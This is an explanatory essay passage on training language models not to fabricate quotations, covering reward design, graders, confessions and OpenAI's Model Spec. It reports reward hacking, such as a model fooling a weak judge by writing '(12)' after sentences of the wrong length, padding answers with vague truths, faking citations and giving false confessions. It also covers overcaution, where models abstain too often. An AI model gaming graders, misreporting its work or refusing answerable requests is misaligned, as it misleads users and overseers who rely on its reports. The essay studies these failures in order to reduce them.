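The simplest remedy for fabrication is to add training examples in which the correct response is that the model doesn't have the requested information. For example, a trainer might pair a request for a mayor's remarks on the library with a transcript in which she never mentions it, and give the answer "I couldn't find any remarks about the library in this transcript." Such examples are easy to write when the model has the document, because the trainer can read it to see what is missing. They are harder to write when the model answers from memory, because the trainer must first test which facts the model can reproduce accurately.

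In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested one way to train models to say when they don't know an answer. They asked a model each training question 256 times. If it never gave the right answer, they changed the answer in the training data to "I don't know". Averaged over four sets of factual questions, wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B working without documents fell from 61 to 11 per cent, but right answers also fell, from 23 to 10 per cent. Wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B, working with retrieved documents, fell only from 54 to 49 per cent.

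The TruthRL method uses reinforcement learning that scores a right answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If a group contains one false answer and one "I don't know", a grader that gives −1 to everything except a right answer scores them equally, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. With TruthRL's scores, training favours the abstention in that group, but it still favours a right answer over an abstention when a group contains both. The model therefore learns to abstain mainly on questions it can't answer.

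These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on one of the four sets, a benchmark called CRAG, with retrieved documents:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Examples that include "I don't know" | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with two scores | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with three scores | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

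Training with two scores produced the most right answers, and the model almost never abstained. Adding the third score lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 points and cut wrong answers by about half. Most newspapers would consider the drop in wrong answers well worth the loss of right ones.

A newspaper using the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed would probably want a penalty above 1 for wrong answers. With a penalty of 1, a model that was 60 per cent sure of a quotation would still raise its expected score by supplying it.

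### Graders that look up the answer

Wei and colleagues had an answer key for every question. Ordinary requests don't come with one, so the grader has to consult sources. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, built such a grader using real requests to chatbots. For each request, they saved up to ten web pages found by searching for a reference answer. When the model being trained answered a request, software picked the eight most relevant extracts from those pages, and a larger model checked the answer against them for contradictions. An answer scored 0 if the larger model found any contradiction, and 1 if it found none or if the answer admitted ignorance.

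The method worked well on facts. On PopQA, a set of short questions, Qwen3-8B's wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, while its right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. After training, the model declined to answer the remaining 55%. In the biographies it wrote, the average number of false claims fell from about 21 to 5, and the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before training and 8.6 after).

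If a developer used this reward for quotations, it would miss most invented ones, because they seldom contradict anything in the saved pages. For example, if those pages do not report what the mayor said about night buses, a false quotation on the subject would receive the full reward. The grader must instead fail any quotation whose words do not appear in the named source. The matching software described in the previous section could do this using very few resources.

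### Rewards for research agents that cite sources

Some AI research assistants search many times before they write a long answer with citations. Developers often train such agents on questions with short answers and reward them only for the final answer. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) points out that an agent trained this way can take a shortcut or make up a step and still earn the full reward. It proposes an extra reward for comprehensive reasoning and cited evidence, which an agent can earn only if its final answer is right.

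Research reports rarely have a single right answer, so *DR Tulu* (2025) grades the citations themselves. The software stores each extract the agent retrieves under an ID, then splits the finished report into claims. One part of the reward is the share of cited IDs that exist in the store. For another part, a language model reads the extracts cited for each claim and awards 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A claim with no citation scores 0 if it needed one and 1 if it did not.

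Checking the citation numbers against the stored documents is the more useful part for preventing fabrication, because an agent gets no credit for citing a document it never retrieved. A developer could apply the same rule to quotations by crediting only those whose words appear in the stored text. This would also have caught an assistant that received a paywall notice but quoted the article behind it.

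Judging support is harder to adapt. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a similar reward, with 60 per cent of the weight on content and 40 per cent on structure. It tells its judge to rate a statement fully supported if "most information" in it comes from the extract. This is reasonable for a paraphrase but far too loose for a quotation, since a model could change a word or drop a condition and still get full marks. Also, if the structural part tests only whether the citations exist, as in *DR Tulu*, an answer whose citations are all real but support nothing still earns 40 per cent of the citation reward.

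### Training a model to report its own shortcuts

OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty separately from the quality of the answer. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, describe a system in which the model answers and then produces a second output, called a "confession". In it, the model lists what a good answer should have achieved, states whether its own answer did so, and notes any uncertainties. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault does not reduce the reward for the original answer.

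Barak and colleagues argue that training can favour honest confessions even when the judge can be fooled, because an honest confession is usually easier to write and to check than a good answer. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the grader. It earns more reward on average by tricking the grader. But if a false confession also has a 50 per cent chance of success, and the judge would accept an honest one more often than that, the model earns more reward on average by confessing honestly.

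They tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The task was to write text in which each sentence had a set number of words. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words. As training went on, the judge got worse at spotting failures in the answers, but the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100 per cent, even though the same weak model judged them.

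A research assistant could use a confession to report whether each quotation appears word for word in a source it opened. This would come after any fabrication but could still alert the reporter before publication. However, the models were more likely to give a false confession when they had broken an instruction out of confusion than when they had broken it deliberately. Many fabricated quotations probably result from such confusion. A model that has mistaken its own summary for a transcript may therefore wrongly report that the quotation is exact.

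Barak and colleagues also acknowledge that a confession reports misbehaviour without preventing it, and that a model may answer honestly only the questions somebody thought to ask. Their judge does not need the right answers, which makes it possible to train on confessions in any task. This is a weakness for quotations, because a judge without the source can't check a model's claim that it copied the words exactly.

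### Developers' rules and sycophancy

Developers have to decide what honesty requires before they can reward it. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranks the possible outcomes when a model is unsure. In the version of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), the order from best to worst is a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, a model that invents a quotation and adds "I believe" does worse than one that gives no quotation.

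In one of the document's examples, a user asks for the MD5 hash of a word, which is a 32-character string calculated from the word. The hash of "hello" is all over the web, so a model may have learned it and should give it. The hash of "gremlin" is not, so the model should say it is unsure and recommend a tool to calculate it. Quoting from memory is much the same, since a model is more likely to have learned a famous line than an obscure remark.

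Other rules in the Model Spec cover the remaining ways a model could produce a false quotation. If glare hides part of a photographed document, the model should ask for a better picture. If a user asks it to translate or reformat a text, it should change nothing else, which ought to protect the quotations in a chapter like Rosenbaum's. But the rule against lying allows the model to invent material where nobody expects the truth, such as official statistics for a satirical article.

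OpenAI also has a rule against sycophancy, under which the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. A developer could train for this with the kind of test proposed earlier for ministers' speeches, rewarding the model only if its answers matched the speech both when the user asked whether the minister had admitted something and when the user assumed so. Some of the speeches would need to contain a real admission, or the model could earn the full reward by contradicting every user. None of the experiments in this section tried this with quotations.

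A written rule does not show how a model behaves. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the Model Spec. GPT-4o scored 72 per cent for compliance, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent. The test can't measure how often a model invents a quotation, because it has only two or three prompts for each part, nearly all of them simple everyday requests. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was also the grader, so it graded its own answers. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

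### A newsroom's checks as rewards

GopherCite's training used quotations. The other experiments tested factual questions, citations in research answers, or whether models admitted to breaking instructions, and most used models far smaller than today's best. Developers who wanted to extend them to quotations could adapt newsroom checks. A grader could open the source, as a fact-checker does. Developers could also inspect the model's answers at random, much as a newsroom audits a reporter's past work, and penalize the model when somebody discovers a fabrication, where a newsroom would publish a correction.

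A reporter may behave well because an editor might check, even if nobody ever does, but a model in training need not anticipate anything. Training makes whatever behavior earned more reward more common, so an inspection affects the model only by changing the rewards.

How often the grader must inspect depends on the penalty. Suppose an invented quotation earns 1 if nobody checks it and loses L if the grader catches it, while abstaining earns 0. If the grader inspects a share q of quotations and catches every invention it inspects, an invented quotation earns on average

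(1 − q) − qL = 1 − q(1 + L)

The expected reward for fabricating a quotation is above zero, and so higher than the reward for abstaining, when q is less than 1/(1 + L), where q is the share of quotations the grader inspects and L is the penalty. With a penalty of 9, the grader must inspect more than 10 per cent of quotations to make abstaining the better choice.

The calculation assumes that the words are certainly false, but a guess is sometimes right. If a guess has probability p of being genuine, it earns p + (1 − p)(1 − q(1 + L)) on average, and the break-even share rises to 1/((1 + L)(1 − p)).

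| Penalty L | Guessing pays below this share if the words are certainly false | Guessing pays below this share if they have a 30% chance of being genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 71% |
| 4 | 20% | 29% |
| 9 | 10% | 14% |
| 19 | 5% | 7% |
| 99 | 1% | 1.4% |

In practice, severe penalties may not make up for checking almost nothing, although the table suggests a developer could save money that way. Chen and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both used a training method that rescales the scores within each group of answers by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose a group contains one abstention and one invented quotation. If the grader does not inspect the quotation, their scores are 0 and 1, which become −1 and 1. If it catches the invention, the scores are 0 and −9, which become 1 and −1. Rescaling shrinks the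 penalty from 9 to 1, so training rewards fabrication on average unless the grader inspects at least half the quotations.

Larger groups reduce the effect but do not remove it. In a group of eight with four abstentions and four inventions, the break-even share for a penalty of 9 is about 28 per cent, and even a very large penalty lowers it only to about 25 per cent. A developer using this method would need to inspect much more often than the simple formula suggests, or change the rescaling.

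Searching a stored source for a quotation is both the easiest check and the most reliable, and a program can do it for every quotation the model writes, so there is no need to sample. Random sampling makes more sense for judging whether a quotation is fair in context, which takes a stronger model or a person.

### Refusing too often

A model can avoid misquoting anyone by always replying "not found", and training can push it toward doing so. Qwen2.5-7B lost more than half of its correct answers after training on examples of "I don't know". Chen and colleagues' grader scores an abstention the same as a correct answer, so only a separate penalty for drifting too far from the original model discourages constant abstention. When they made that penalty too weak, the model earned rewards by writing very short, uninformative answers.

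The best way to keep a model from abstaining unnecessarily is to reward a genuine quotation more than an abstention, as TruthRL does for correct answers, and to train on plenty of requests that can be met from the source. OpenAI also objects to unnecessary caution, and counts "This question is too hard for me" as a violation when the model could have attempted the problem.

Harsh penalties make the grader's errors more harmful. Suppose the grader checks every quotation, awards 1 point for each one it accepts, deducts 9 for each one it rejects, and wrongly rejects one genuine quotation in ten. A genuine quotation then scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 on average, the same as abstaining, so the scoring gives the model no incentive to quote anyone. The grader therefore has to handle dashes, ellipses and faulty transcripts correctly before a developer raises the penalty.

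### Safe but useless quotations

A model can also satisfy the grader with quotations that are accurate but useless. For example, if a reporter asks what the mayor thinks about bus fares, the model could quote the mayor saying "Good evening, everybody", which would pass any text search but doesn't answer the question.

Chen and colleagues saw an equivalent problem with facts. In one comparison, they rewarded a model for the share of its claims that the saved pages supported. It learned to add irrelevant truths and prefer vague statements that nobody could dispute. Its score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares the quality of answers, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. With their all-or-nothing reward, the score fell only to 53.9, perhaps because padding an answer with safe statements no longer made up for an error. However, an all-or-nothing reward would still accept a genuine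 but trivial quotation, such as "Good evening, everybody".

GopherCite's raters checked for relevance as well as support. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, the model answered that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page that made the same claim. The raters accepted the quotation as support but rejected the answer as implausible. A developer could combine a relevance check with the text search by giving credit for relevance only after a quotation has passed the search. A person or model would still have to judge relevance, and that judgement is much easier to fool than a search.

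### Graders that make mistakes

Even checking whether a source exists is harder than it sounds. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* reports that database look-ups agreed with human labels on 46 per cent of 50 citations, and that adding a language model that could search the web raised agreement to 96 per cent. But a grader that approved everything would have scored 88 per cent, because that share of the sample was real.

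On a later sample of 150 citations, which contained more fabrications, the combined system's weighted accuracy was about 72 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for approving every citation. It caught 78 per cent of the fabrications. If a grader misses the other 22 per cent, the break-even inspection rate for a penalty of 9 rises from 10 to nearly 13 per cent. The problem is probably worse in training, because the model is rewarded for whichever fabrications the grader misses, so those become more common.

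The grader also can't check quotations from sources it can't open, such as paywalled articles. If it treats these quotations as fabricated, the model learns to avoid quoting newspapers that charge their readers. If it accepts them, the model learns that it can attribute invented remarks to paywalled articles without being penalized. The developer should leave such answers out of the training or give the grader copies of the sources.

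Saving the source first avoids most of these problems for quotations, because gaps in a database's coverage or a website's cookie notice do not affect a text search of a saved transcript. Grading whether a quotation is fair will remain open to manipulation.

### Users who like a confident answer

Developers also have to sell their products, and an assistant that often reports finding nothing may lose users to one that always gives an answer. Chen and colleagues found some support for this worry. When they trained a model on another model's ratings of overall quality, the share of false claims in its long answers rose from 61.9 to 65.4 per cent. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale, because the rating model gave more weight to detail.

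But their all-or-nothing reward cut the share of false claims to 37.5 per cent with almost no loss on AlpacaEval, so honesty need not make answers less appealing. A language model judged the answers in that test, and the result may not hold for people. The test also judged whole answers to general requests, and a user who asked for three quotations and got one might be less forgiving.

Reporters have more reason than most users to prefer a shorter answer that leaves out doubtful quotations, since they can lose their jobs over a false quotation but may need only a phone call to replace a missing one. A developer could let them choose by offering a stricter setting for research. Menick and colleagues could similarly adjust how readily GopherCite declined to answer by moving a threshold, without retraining the model.
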